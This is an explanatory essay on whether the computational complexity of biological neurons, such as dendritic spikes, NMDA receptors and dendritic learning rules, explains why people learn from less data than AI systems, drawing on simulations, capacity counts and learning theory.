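# Does the complexity of biological neurons explain why people learn from less data than AI?

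## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made up of many small connected units. Engineers call the units neurons, after the cells of the brain, but they are drastically simpler than those cells. Leading AI systems, which are networks of this kind, now pass licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts. They needed an enormous amount of text to learn to do this. Even openly published language models (AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next) routinely train on trillions of words, whereas a child hears at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to the estimate used in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word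 learning* (Frank, 2026).

One proposed explanation is that a biological neuron does far more than an artificial one, and that this extra machinery may let people learn from less data. The success of language models has pushed the argument in this direction. In *Local processors*, a review by neuroscientists in Melbourne, Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) grant that today's models have abilities people once thought unattainable, then look to the neuron for ways to improve learning, memory and energy use. Whether the explanation is any good depends on which of several claims about neurons it rests on.

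### The cell and the unit

A biological neuron receives signals on its dendrites, branches that spread from the cell body. Signals cross from one neuron to another at synapses, and each synapse has a strength, which is how much its input affects the receiving cell. When enough excitation reaches the cell body, the neuron fires, sending an electrical pulse down its outgoing fibre, the axon, to other neurons. Plasticity is lasting change in the strength or wiring of synapses, and many neuroscientists regard it as the main physical basis of learning.

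The artificial unit keeps the weighted connections and drops the tree. As Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, recounts, it has changed little in the eighty years since McCulloch and Pitts modelled the neuron as a device that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a threshold. Neuroscientists call it a point neuron, since all its inputs arrive, in effect, at a single point. A point neuron with inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$ and weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ produces

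$$y = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where $b$ is a constant offset and $\varphi$ is one fixed nonlinear function, such as a threshold.

In many real neurons the branches do some work before the cell body does. A branch that receives several inputs close together in time can produce a dendritic spike, a local jump in voltage larger than the sum of the inputs behind it. Neuron complexity, for present purposes, is whatever computation a single neuron does beyond summing its inputs and firing at a threshold. A simple mathematical version, which *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* uses, treats each branch $j$ as a point neuron with its own weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ and lets the cell body add up the results:

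$$h = \sum_j \sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

Branches can let one neuron do what would otherwise take several point neurons. Suppose a neuron has four inputs, with A and B on one branch and C and D on another. Each branch responds only when both of its inputs are active, and the neuron fires if either branch responds. It then fires for A with B and for C with D, but not for A with C or B with D. No point neuron with a threshold can do this, whatever its weights. To fire for the first two pairs, it would need the weights of A and B to reach the threshold, and those of C and D to reach it too, so all four would add up to at least twice the threshold. To stay silent for the other two pairs, it would need the same four weights to add up to less than twice the threshold. Three point neurons in two layers can do it, with one detecting A and B, another detecting C and D, and the third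 firing if either of them does. Much of the dispute is about this trade-off between one branched neuron and a few point neurons.

The weights and offsets of an artificial network are its parameters. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, defines parameters as the learned numerical values that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Training sets these values. The network produces an output, and an algorithm measures how wrong it is and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the error smaller, repeating this across a vast collection of examples. Use, which engineers call inference, comes afterwards, and in most systems the parameters then stay fixed. What a user tells a chatbot can influence its replies for as long as the text remains in its input, but it doesn't change the weights. Brains don't separate training from use in this way,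 and a conversation can change the synapses that carry it.

### What a system can do and how it learns

Raw capability is what a trained system can do, whatever it took to train it. To illustrate how this differs from learning, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described two students of competitive programming to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. They may perform about equally well in a contest, but Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks AI models are like the first student, but even more so.

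The AI researcher François Chollet built *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) on the same distinction. He argues that skill is the output of learning, and that developers can produce as much of it as they like by supplying unlimited experience or unlimited priors, without improving a system's ability to handle something new. A prior is what a learner brings to a task before seeing its data, whether from evolution, earlier experience or design. Comparing two learners therefore requires accounting for each one's priors and amount of practice. Chollet reserves the word "intelligence" for efficiency at acquiring skills, but one need not adopt that definition. A system that drafts a good contract is useful however it acquired the ability, and for many purposes only raw capability matters.

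Where people do seem to be ahead of AI is in learning, and there are at least three gaps.

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Sutskever's example is a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice. The teenager also has some fifteen years of looking at the world and a visual system that evolution has refined for far longer. Sutskever thinks that his own ability to recognise cars was good enough for driving when he was five. The measure therefore depends on what is counted, and the teenager seems less sample-efficient if one counts all experience since birth rather than only the ten hours.

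Continual learning means learning new things in sequence without losing the old ones or retraining from scratch. A nurse who moves to a new ward learns its routines in a few weeks without going back to nursing school, and still knows how to take blood pressure. Artificial networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. Hu and colleagues attribute this to updates for the new task overwriting parameters that the old task relied on.

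Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when inputs or situations differ from those encountered during learning. A driver who learned in one car on dry roads can usually cope with a hired car in the rain. Sutskever calls human robustness "really staggering". He contrasts it with AI models that introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first, then bring back the first when the user points out the second.

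One of these gaps can exist without the others. A student who crams the night before an exam, for example, learns quickly but has forgotten most of the material by summer. So the complexity of neurons may explain one gap without explaining the others.

### Three claims about neurons

Sutskever says in passing that human neurons may "do more compute than we think". *Drawing Inspiration from Biological Dendrites to Empower Artificial Neural Networks* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2021) is more specific, listing the anatomy of dendrites, their nonlinear responses and their local plasticity rules as separate features that AI might borrow. At least three claims are worth separating, because people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

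The computation claim is that a single neuron computes more than a point neuron. Fitch calls each neuron "a powerful computer in its own right". By itself, this is a claim about capacity. It implies that a network of point neurons needs more units to match a given number of brain cells, but it doesn't directly imply anything about how many examples either one needs. Sample efficiency would improve only if the patterns that dendritic branches detect easily are also common in the world, in which case the shape of the dendritic tree would work as a built-in prior. A similar match could improve robustness. The claim implies nothing about continual learning, since a richer unit can overwrite its old weights as readily as a simple one.

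*Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between complex neurons being useful and being necessary. If one neuron is equivalent to a whole network of point neurons, then a larger network of point neurons can do the same job, and the equivalence could be read as evidence that the brain's elaborate cells are dispensable. The summing model above fits this reading: each branch has the processing capacity of one point neuron, and the branches typically lose information because they share a single output.

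The computation claim would be false if a single point neuron reproduced the firing of a real cell under realistic inputs. The claim could also be true but explain none of the gaps in learning. This would be the case if the cell is as complex as Fitch thinks, but dendritic and ordinary networks with the same number of parameters learned equally well from the same examples.

The learning-rule claim is that the structure of neurons allows a better way of changing synapses. Any such rule has to solve credit assignment, which means working out which connections caused an error and so should change. AI training does this with backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed and giving each its own precise correction. Von Hünerbein and colleagues give two reasons why it is hard to see how a brain could do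 this. First, the correction for a synapse depends on errors far away and on the strengths of other synapses along the route, and this information isn't available at the synapse itself. Second, the error is known only after activity has passed through the whole network, by which time the cells may be responding to something else.

A synapse that used only the activity of the two neurons it joins would avoid both problems. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed such a rule in the 1940s, in which a connection strengthens when both neurons are active together, but it contains no error signal. Chemicals that broadcast reward or surprise can supply one, though they mostly act slowly and affect large numbers of synapses in the same way. Dendrites can provide a more specific error signal. A dendritic branch and the cell body can hold different voltages, so one neuron can carry its own prediction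 in one place and a teaching signal in another, and a synapse can change according to the mismatch.

Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that such compartments are necessary for powerful learning from local signals in real time. Even if they are right, a dendritic rule that approximates backpropagation would explain how brains learn difficult things at all, but not why they need less data than AI systems, which already use backpropagation. To explain that, the rule would have to get more out of each example than backpropagation does, which is a much stronger claim. The rule would only partly explain continual learning, because it would let a brain learn while it acts, with no separate training phase, but would not guarantee that old skills survive. Robustness would improve only if the rule also tended to find solutions that carry over better to new situations.

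The learning-rule claim would be weaker if animals learned just as fast when experimenters blocked the dendritic signals, or if artificial networks using a dendritic rule needed as many examples as networks using backpropagation. Evidence that neurons keep their signals apart in some other way would also weaken it. Von Hünerbein and colleagues consider calcium levels and separate phases of activity, such as waking and sleep, but add that nobody has yet shown these can support the same depth of learning.

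The memory claim is that the structure of neurons protects what they have already learned. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny protrusions from the dendrites that grow, shrink and disappear with experience. Hu and colleagues favour an account in which new learning adds or enlarges spines at some sites on the dendrites and leaves stable spines elsewhere alone. Inhibition may help, since inhibitory inputs to one branch can switch off plasticity there while the rest of the cell keeps learning.

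The clear prediction here is about continual learning. A learner has no earlier lessons to protect on its first task, so the claim predicts no gain in sample efficiency at the start. The gain could be large over years, because someone who keeps old lessons can use them on new problems. Protected memories would make behavior more robust by keeping rarely used skills available, but they would help little in a situation unlike any before it.

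The memory claim would be weaker if memories survived after experimenters had undone the changes on particular branches, or if networks of point neurons forgot no more than dendritic ones when both had the same hints about which task they were on. Fitch also objects that even the longest-lasting changes in spines probably persist for a few months at most, while the meanings of words learned in early childhood can last a lifetime. He concludes that synapses cannot be the only store, and looks for other stores inside the cell. If he is right, complex neurons might still explain why people remember so well, but stable spines would not be the reason.

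### Biology without complex neurons

People's learning advantage could come from biology without coming from the complexity of their neurons. Chollet, drawing on developmental psychology, describes a small stock of knowledge that people probably have from birth: that objects hold together and do not vanish, that some things act on purpose, that small numbers can be compared and added, and some elementary geometry. This knowledge came from evolution, and other primates share most of it. Inborn drives are another candidate. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions supply a rough running estimate of how well things are going, and that such an estimate lets a teenager correct his driving without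 a teacher.

Brain size and a long childhood are also biological facts. Frank points out that memory and processing speed improve greatly over the first three years, that children use the language they already know to learn more of it, and that exchanges with caregivers may grow richer.

None of this requires a neuron more complex than a point neuron. In principle, an engineer could give a network of point neurons more parameters, built-in assumptions about objects, a reward signal, or training that resembles a childhood. Sutskever argues against relying too heavily on inborn knowledge as an explanation, because people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people might simply have "better machine learning, period". But a better way of learning could also run on point neurons, so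 his inference doesn't show that the complexity of biological neurons matters. Showing that would take an experiment that changes the neuron and holds the other factors fixed, including the priors, the number of parameters and the data.

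## Simulations and recordings of how much one neuron computes

Nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs together with its output. A pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, has thousands of synapses spread over its branches, and an experimenter would have to track all of them at once, millisecond by millisecond. Most of the evidence for the computation claim therefore comes from detailed computer models, which researchers build from recordings and can test with any input.

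### Copying a simulated neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to imitate a simulated pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. If a small network can copy the cell, the cell's computation is simple, and if only a large network can, the computation is probably more complicated.

They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple point-neuron model that adds up its inputs, lets them fade over about 20 milliseconds and fires at a threshold. As expected, a network with a single hidden unit copied it almost perfectly.

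The layer 5 cell was far more elaborate, with 639 compartments (small stretches of membrane, each with its own voltage) covering the whole tree. The team sent the tree random excitatory and inhibitory signals at varying rates, up to the equivalent of 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. The cell fired about once a second. For every millisecond, the copying network had to predict from the recent input whether the cell would fire and what the voltage at its cell body would be.

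The team scored the copies by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the network gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect copy scores 1.

| Simulated cell | Copying network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | One hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Full layer 5 cell | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9769 |
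| Full layer 5 cell | Seven layers of 128 units | 0.9911 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |

The seven-layer network was temporally convolutional: each layer applied the same filters at every moment in time. The peer-reviewed version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the depth as five to eight layers and reports that the network also performed well on inputs very different from those it had trained on.

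Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* loosely describes the target as 99% accuracy. The cell is silent in about 999 milliseconds out of every 1,000, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9% of the time. The one-layer copy of the full cell also does better than the word "failure" suggests, since it ranks a firing millisecond above a silent one nearly 98% of the time. Adding layers raises that figure by about one percentage point, which could matter a great deal if the exact timing of spikes carries information, but little otherwise.

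Seven layers of 128 units make 896 units. ELSC, the researchers' institute, gives a range of 600 to 900 point neurons per cortical neuron in *In the Spotlight*, and Quanta gives about 1,000. These figures don't mean that a cell is a thousand times as complex as an artificial unit. London told Quanta that the relation between a network's layers and its complexity isn't obvious, and that a single, enormously wide layer might eventually be enough. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because their training might have missed a much smaller network, and they searched only two kinds of architecture. The same cautions apply to any estimate of brain compute that uses these figures.

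An older model needed far fewer layers. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel modelled a pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network, with the branches as the first layer and the cell body as the second. This is the summing model described earlier with a threshold added at the end. Beniaguev and colleagues say their own model needed more layers because it included a realistic number of inputs, the full dendritic machinery and millisecond timing, which the earlier work lacked. Two layers may be enough to estimate roughly how fast the cell fires.

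### Why NMDA receptors make the difference

Receptors are proteins at a synapse that detect the chemical the sending cell releases, which at excitatory synapses is glutamate. AMPA receptors open as soon as glutamate arrives, and in the simulation their current faded in about 3 milliseconds. NMDA receptors need glutamate too, but at the cell's resting voltage a magnesium ion plugs the pore, and the plug comes loose only as the voltage rises. The standard formula for the unplugged fraction is

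$$B(V) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{[\mathrm{Mg}]}{3.57}\, e^{-\gamma V}}$$

where $V$ is the local voltage in millivolts, $[\mathrm{Mg}]$ is the magnesium concentration in millimolar and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the plug responds to voltage. With the simulation's value of 0.08 for $\gamma$ and a typical magnesium concentration of 1, about 1% of the receptors are free at −70 millivolts, 13% at −40 and 42% at −20.

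When several neighbouring synapses on one thin branch become active within a few tens of milliseconds, their AMPA current raises the local voltage slightly, which unblocks some NMDA receptors. Current through those receptors raises the voltage further, which unblocks more of them. Past a certain point, this feedback makes the branch jump to a high voltage, called an NMDA spike, which is one kind of dendritic spike. The voltage stays high for a while because NMDA current fades far more slowly than AMPA current (over about 70 milliseconds in the simulation). If the same synapses were scattered across separate branches, each would produce a small voltage bump, and the cell body would add up the bumps much as a point neuron does.

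The effect of one synapse therefore depends on what its neighbours are doing, which a weighted sum cannot capture. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA current and raised the input to keep the cell firing at about the same rate, a network with one hidden layer was enough to copy it. Synapses at the far top of the dendritic tree then had almost no influence on the cell's output. But a single hidden unit, which had been enough to copy the integrate-and-fire neuron, could not copy this simplified cell, so the remaining dendritic mechanisms still contribute to the computation.

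They also looked at a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, from a model of a mouse cell. A network with four hidden units copied the branch's behavior. One of those units responded best when activity swept from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, so a single branch is sensitive to the order in which its inputs arrive as well as their number.

### Human neurons

In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from the dendrites of human neurons in living tissue outside the body. They found a new kind of dendritic spike that depends on calcium. Ordinary spikes are all-or-nothing, but these are largest when the input just reaches threshold and shrink as the input grows stronger.

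A dendrite like that can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), responding to input X or input Y but not to both. A point neuron with a threshold cannot, because if X and Y each reach the threshold alone, they also reach it together. Gidon and colleagues got the XOR result from a computer model built on their recordings, not from recording a human neuron solving XOR, as Medical Xpress (2020) reported. In that model, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025), a zone on the apical dendrite, the large branch that rises from the top of the cell, computes XOR. Other branches respond only when their inputs coincide, and the cell body fires if any of these parts delivers enough input.

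XOR also doesn't require a dendritic tree. An engineer could make a point neuron compute it by choosing a function $\varphi$ that rises and then falls, so that the output is high when the sum is 1 and low when the sum is 2.

*Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, reports that human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 have about 11.6 millimetres of dendrite on average, compared with 5.5 in rodents, though individual cells vary widely. Shapira and colleagues describe simulations in which human cells could host about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, and rat cells about 14.

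Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, turned the copying method into a yardstick. They built models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells and trained the same three-layer network to copy each one. The worse the copy, the higher the cell's Functional Complexity Index, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{FCI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1 - \mathrm{AUC})\big)$$

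The human cells averaged 0.38 on the index and the rat cells 0.22. The difference shrank but didn't disappear when the team gave every cell rat synapses, so both the shape of the human dendrites and their stronger, steeper NMDA receptors contribute to it. Total dendritic area alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. The team has since published the work in PNAS, and it released three trained networks per cell on Hugging Face as *FCI neuron TCNs*, so other researchers can check the scores.

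Putting the two averages back through the formula gives an AUC of about 0.994 for the human cells and 0.997 for the rat cells. A modest three-layer network therefore copies both well, though the human cells are somewhat harder to copy. A cell can also be hard to copy without being useful, since one that responded arbitrarily to every pattern would score very high on this index. *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, the title of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's press release about the PNAS paper, is a much stronger claim than a comparison of 24 simulated cells can support.

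### Does a living brain use it?

The simulated layer 5 cell received random input. Real input might group related signals on the same branch, which would engage the NMDA mechanism more often, or scatter them across branches, which would make the cell behave more like a point neuron.

*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against a large role for neuronal complexity. Lynn modelled neuronal activity from several brain regions and species, allowing each neuron to depend on each of its inputs separately but assuming nothing about combinations of inputs. Mathematically, this model is a point neuron with a smooth S-shaped output. It explained most of the variability in activity and predicted more complicated dependencies that Lynn had not built into it. He concludes that simple artificial models describe most neurons, whatever their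 biophysical details.

Lynn's result and the simulations can both be right. A neuron may be able to respond to special combinations of inputs but rarely receive them. Recordings also capture only some of a neuron's inputs and don't show where on the tree each one arrives, so a dozen synapses acting together on one branch could easily go unnoticed. Models that ignore these combinations explain most of the variability, but the rest might be important. Still, if combinations on branches governed everyday firing, those models should have done badly.

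There is evidence that dendrites are active in living animals as well as in simulations. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite recordings by Moore and colleagues (2017) from freely behaving animals, in which dendritic spikes were several times as frequent as spikes at the cell body. However, frequent dendritic spikes don't by themselves show that the cell's output depends on which inputs arrived together. Gidon's co-author Matthew Larkum said in remarks carried by ECN Berlin that researchers lacked information about how the human dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

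Neurons may also have large dendritic trees for reasons unrelated to computation within the cell. A neuron needs a tree just to connect with thousands of other neurons. *Of mice and men*, a 2025 computer reconstruction of the upper cortical layers in both species, links the shape of human dendrites to more complex networks between cells. Von Hünerbein and colleagues warn that evolution leaves behind features that are by-products or suboptimal, such as the long detour of the giraffe's laryngeal nerve, so the presence of an elaborate structure is poor evidence of what it is for.

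### Counting what branches can store

*Memory Capacity of Linear vs. Nonlinear Models of Dendritic Integration*, a conference paper by Poirazi and Mel that preceded their fuller 2001 study, calculates how much memory capacity a neuron could gain if the brain does use its branches. The model neuron has $m$ branches with $k$ synaptic sites each, and any of $d$ input lines can connect to any site. Every connection has the same strength, so the neuron can store information only in which lines connect where.

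A cell with four input lines (A, B, C and D) and two branches of two sites each can be wired in 55 ways. Each branch can hold one of 10 combinations (AA, BB, CC, DD, AB, AC, AD, BC, BD or CD). Because the order of the branches doesn't matter, there are 45 pairs of different branches and 10 pairs of identical ones.

Now remove the branch nonlinearity, so that the cell simply adds up all four connections. It no longer matters which branch a connection sits on, only how many connections each line has, and there are 35 ways to share four connections among four lines. The wirings AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC are three different cells when branches are nonlinear, but they are the same cell when everything goes into one sum. In general the counts are

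$$N_{\text{branched}} = \binom{\binom{k+d-1}{k} + m - 1}{m}, \qquad N_{\text{linear}} = \binom{mk+d-1}{mk}$$

Poirazi and Mel measure capacity in bits, as twice the base-2 logarithm of the count. They double the logarithm because each of their model cells has one set of connections that adds to its response and another that subtracts from it.

The gap is small in this toy case but grows quickly. For 10,000 synapses from 400 input lines, the formula predicts 23 times the capacity of the linear cell. When Poirazi and Mel trained simulated cells to memorise randomly labelled patterns, the branched cell stored about 15 times as many as the linear one. The best arrangement was around 1,000 branches with 10 synapses each. Real cells probably have far fewer than 1,000 independent units. If each simultaneous NMDA spike counts as one branch, the human cell has 25 branches and the rat cell has 14.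 With the same 10,000 synapses and 400 input lines, the formula then predicts roughly eight times the linear cell's capacity for the human cell and six times for the rat cell.

These results assume that synapses have only one strength. Poirazi and Mel made this assumption because some experiments suggested that real synapses have only a few stable states. The weights of artificial networks can take many more values, and a network can store information in those values as well as in its wiring, so an engineer can't use the 23-fold figure to predict the effect of adding branches to an AI system.

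### Why a larger repertoire need not mean faster learning

Expressive power is the range of functions that a system can represent with some setting of its connections. The copying experiments and the capacity count are evidence about expressive power. How much data a system needs to learn also depends on how hard the right setting is to find, and a larger range of functions can make the search longer.

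A basic result in learning theory makes the point. Suppose a learner has a finite list $H$ of candidate functions, one of which is correct, and it picks any candidate that fits all the examples so far. To be sure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that its error rate is no more than $\varepsilon$, it is enough to see

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

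examples. For 95% confidence of an error rate below 10%, the linear cell with 35 wirings needs 66 examples and the branched cell with 55 needs 71. The branched cell has more wrong answers to rule out. With 10,000 synapses, where the capacity in bits is 23 times larger, the first term in the brackets is 23 times larger as well.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and it holds only if the correct function is on the list. If the right behaviour is to fire for A with B and for C with D, the branched cell can learn it, but the linear cell can't, however many examples it gets. If the right behaviour is to fire when enough inputs are active, both cells can represent it, and the branched cell's extra options don't help. Learners do better than the guarantee when their prior favours the kinds of function that occur in the world.

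Poirazi and Mel call this representational bias, and warn that a cell's parameters may suit one learning problem better than another even when total capacity is equal. They chose random patterns with random labels so that neither type of cell would have this advantage. That was the right design for measuring memory, but it can't support any conclusion about sample efficiency, because a cell that has memorised every randomly labelled pattern can still only guess the label of a new one.

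Increasing storage can even slow learning. To use the extra capacity, a cell has to change which inputs connect to which branch by growing and removing synapses, rather than just adjusting their strength. Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda, who reviewed this kind of rewiring in the cortex, expect it to increase storage substantially but slow learning.

A more promising link between complex neurons and sample efficiency comes from the copying experiment. In the network that imitates the layer 5 cell, only the input layer corresponds to synapses. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that plasticity in a real neuron could change only that layer, while the deeper layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. A brain built from such cells would contain many small networks with most of their weights already set. If evolution set those weights well, they would be a useful prior, and the brain would have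 far fewer weights to learn than a network of point neurons learning the same functions from scratch.

Segev told Quanta that, given these results, AI developers should replace each simple unit with one that is itself deep, perhaps a five-layer network. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, replied that it is an open question whether this would bring a computational advantage. One reason for doubt is that the copying network reproduces the cell's behavior with ordinary artificial units.

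In *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint on pyramidal cells, harder tasks used more of the dendritic machinery, and performance dropped markedly when the researchers removed NMDA mechanisms or collapsed the dendritic tree. This supports the view that the tree extends what one cell can do. How many examples a cell needs to learn is a separate measurement. The layer 5 simulation could not provide it because the simulated cell's synapses stayed fixed while an artificial network learned to imitate the cell.

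## Theories of how dendrites and synapses could improve learning and memory

The copying experiments left out two problems of learning because the simulated cell's synapses never changed. A brain has to work out which synapses caused a mistake, and it has to keep new lessons from wiping out earlier ones. Theories of dendrites mostly address the first problem, and theories of synapses with several internal states address the second.

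### Why a cell cannot run backpropagation as written

Take a chain of three cells in which A drives B through a synapse of strength $w$, and B drives C through a synapse of strength $v$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each cell's activity is its input multiplied by the strength of the synapse. If A's activity is $a = 1$, with $w = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, then B's activity is $b = 0.5$ and C's is 1. If C's activity should have been 2, the error is $e = 1$. Backpropagation then changes the two strengths by

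$$\Delta v = \eta\, e\, b = 0.5\,\eta, \qquad \Delta w = \eta\, e\, v\, a = 2\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step.

A real synapse between B and C could in principle make the first change, because B's activity and C's error are both present there. The second change depends on $v$, the strength of a synapse on a different cell. In a deeper network, the correction for $w$ would depend on the strengths of all the connections between it and the output.

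An axon carries pulses in one direction, so the error can't return along the connection from B to C. The cortex has connections from higher areas back to lower ones, but these are separate synapses with their own strengths, and biologists know of no mechanism that copies a strength from one synapse to another. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987. Some models avoid the problem by using feedback connections of random, fixed strength. Learning gradually pulls the forward strengths into rough agreement with the feedback, so the corrections become approximately right, but von Hünerbein and colleagues cite studies in which this method performed poorly in deeper networks and on harder tasks. They also describe newer methods that estimate the forward strengths from noise in the cells' activity.

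Another difficulty is that the error arrives after the activity that caused it. For tasks that unfold over time, standard backpropagation stores the network's whole history and works through it in reverse, which no cell could do.

Even if the feedback arrived promptly through connections of the right strength, it would still have to stay separate from the cell's ordinary input. If it simply added to B's activity, then activity driven by A would be indistinguishable, at a synapse on B, from activity caused by feedback that B should have been active. Dendrites could keep the two signals separate.

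### A dendrite that predicts its own cell body

Urbanczik and Senn (2014), in *Learning by the Dendritic Prediction of Somatic Spiking*, modelled a neuron with two compartments, a dendrite and a cell body. Ordinary input arrives on the dendrite through synapses that can change. Teaching input arrives directly at the cell body and pulls its voltage towards a target. Without a teacher, the cell body's voltage would be a slightly weakened copy of the dendrite's voltage $V$:

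$$V^* = \frac{g_D}{g_D + g_L}\,V$$

Here $g_D$ is how easily current flows from dendrite to cell body, and $g_L$ is how easily it leaks away. With their values of 2 and 0.1, $V^*$ is about 95% of $V$. The function $\varphi$ converts voltage into a firing rate, so $\varphi(V^*)$ is the rate at which the dendrite alone would make the cell fire. Urbanczik and Senn call this the dendritic prediction. The rule changes synapse $i$ in proportion to

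$$\big(S(t) - \varphi(V^*)\big)\; h(V^*)\; \mathrm{PSP}_i(t)$$

where $S(t)$ is the record of the cell body's spikes, $\mathrm{PSP}_i(t)$ is the voltage trace left by that synapse's recent input, and $h$ is a positive weighting factor. Everything in the formula is available at the synapse, because spikes from the cell body travel back into the dendrites. A single spike is all or nothing, so the first bracket is never exactly zero at any one moment, but its average over time is the actual firing rate minus the predicted one.

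In a simple example, a cell has one synapse of strength 0.5, which receives steady input with a trace of 1. In the model's units, 0 is the resting voltage of −70 millivolts and 1 is −55 millivolts. The dendrite alone would bring the cell body to 0.48, where it would fire 19 times a second. A teaching signal pulls the cell body towards 1, where it would fire 100 times a second. If this pull is as strong as the leak and the dendrite combined, the cell body settles halfway between the two, at 0.74, and fires 53 times a second. This is higher than the 19 predicted from the dendrite alone, so the synapse strengthens. The table uses average firing rates, an illustrative learning rate of 0.01 and one update every 100 milliseconds.

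| Stage | Synapse strength | Predicted rate (per second) | Actual rate with teacher (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 19 | 53 |
| After one update | 0.65 | 34 | 65 |
| After two updates | 0.77 | 51 | 76 |
| End of learning | 1.05 | 100 | 100 |

As the synapse strengthens, the dendrite contributes more, so the cell's actual firing rate rises. Learning stops when the dendrite produces the target rate by itself. The teaching input can then be removed without changing the cell's firing. A simple Hebbian rule would keep strengthening the synapse as long as both cells were active.

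A point neuron has only one voltage, so it can't represent both its actual output and its target output at the same time. Earlier models got around this by alternating between a learning phase, in which the target overrides the cell's output, and a recall phase, in which learning is switched off. Urbanczik and Senn's model neuron doesn't need to alternate between these phases.

The rule works, but it needs many examples. In one simulation, a network of 500 such cells stored four patterns of activity over 500 seconds. Each presentation lasted about half a second, so there were roughly 1,000 presentations, or 250 per pattern.

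The same group looked for an advantage of one branched cell over an equivalent network of point neurons. *Reinforcement learning in dendritic structures* (Schiess, Urbanczik and Senn, 2011) identifies one: the cell's own spikes travel straight back to its branches, whereas a network would need extra connections to carry the same feedback. *Gradient estimation in dendritic reinforcement learning* (2012) compared two rules for a branched cell learning from reward. One used only information from the branch where the synapse sat, and the other also used feedback from the cell body. Adding this feedback greatly improved learning. Both rules ran on branched cells, so the comparison doesn't show whether such a cell would beat a point-neuron network trained with backpropagation.

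### Sending errors through many layers

Urbanczik and Senn's rule requires a teaching signal at every cell. The cells that produce a network's output can be given one, but the hidden cells between input and output can't, because their correct activity isn't known in advance. *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (Sacramento, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each hidden cell computes its own error signal in its apical dendrite.

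In one model, each pyramidal cell has three compartments: the cell body, the basal dendrites near it, and the apical dendrite. The basal dendrites receive input from the layer below, and the apical dendrite receives feedback from the layer above. Nearby inhibitory cells learn to imitate the feedback that would arrive if the layer above were not being corrected, and they subtract it at the apical dendrite. The apical dendrite therefore stays silent unless the layer above is being corrected. During a correction, the difference between the feedback and the inhibition is the error.

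In the chain of three cells, C's activity is 1 and should be 2, and a teaching signal nudges it a fifth of the way, to 1.2. C sends feedback to B through a connection of strength 2, so the excitation at B's apical dendrite is 2.4. The inhibitory cell still supplies the expected amount of inhibition, 2 × 1 = 2, which leaves 0.4 of excess excitation. This is a fifth of the error that backpropagation assigns to B, which is 2. The excess excitation spreads to B's cell body and slightly changes its firing, and the synapse from A adjusts by a version of Urbanczik and Senn's rule.

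The example works because the feedback strength equals $v$. With a random feedback strength of 0.7, the remainder would be 0.14, which has the right sign but the wrong size. More generally, Sacramento and colleagues proved that their rule makes the same weight changes as backpropagation, up to a constant factor, in the limit of very weak feedback whose strengths mirror the forward ones.

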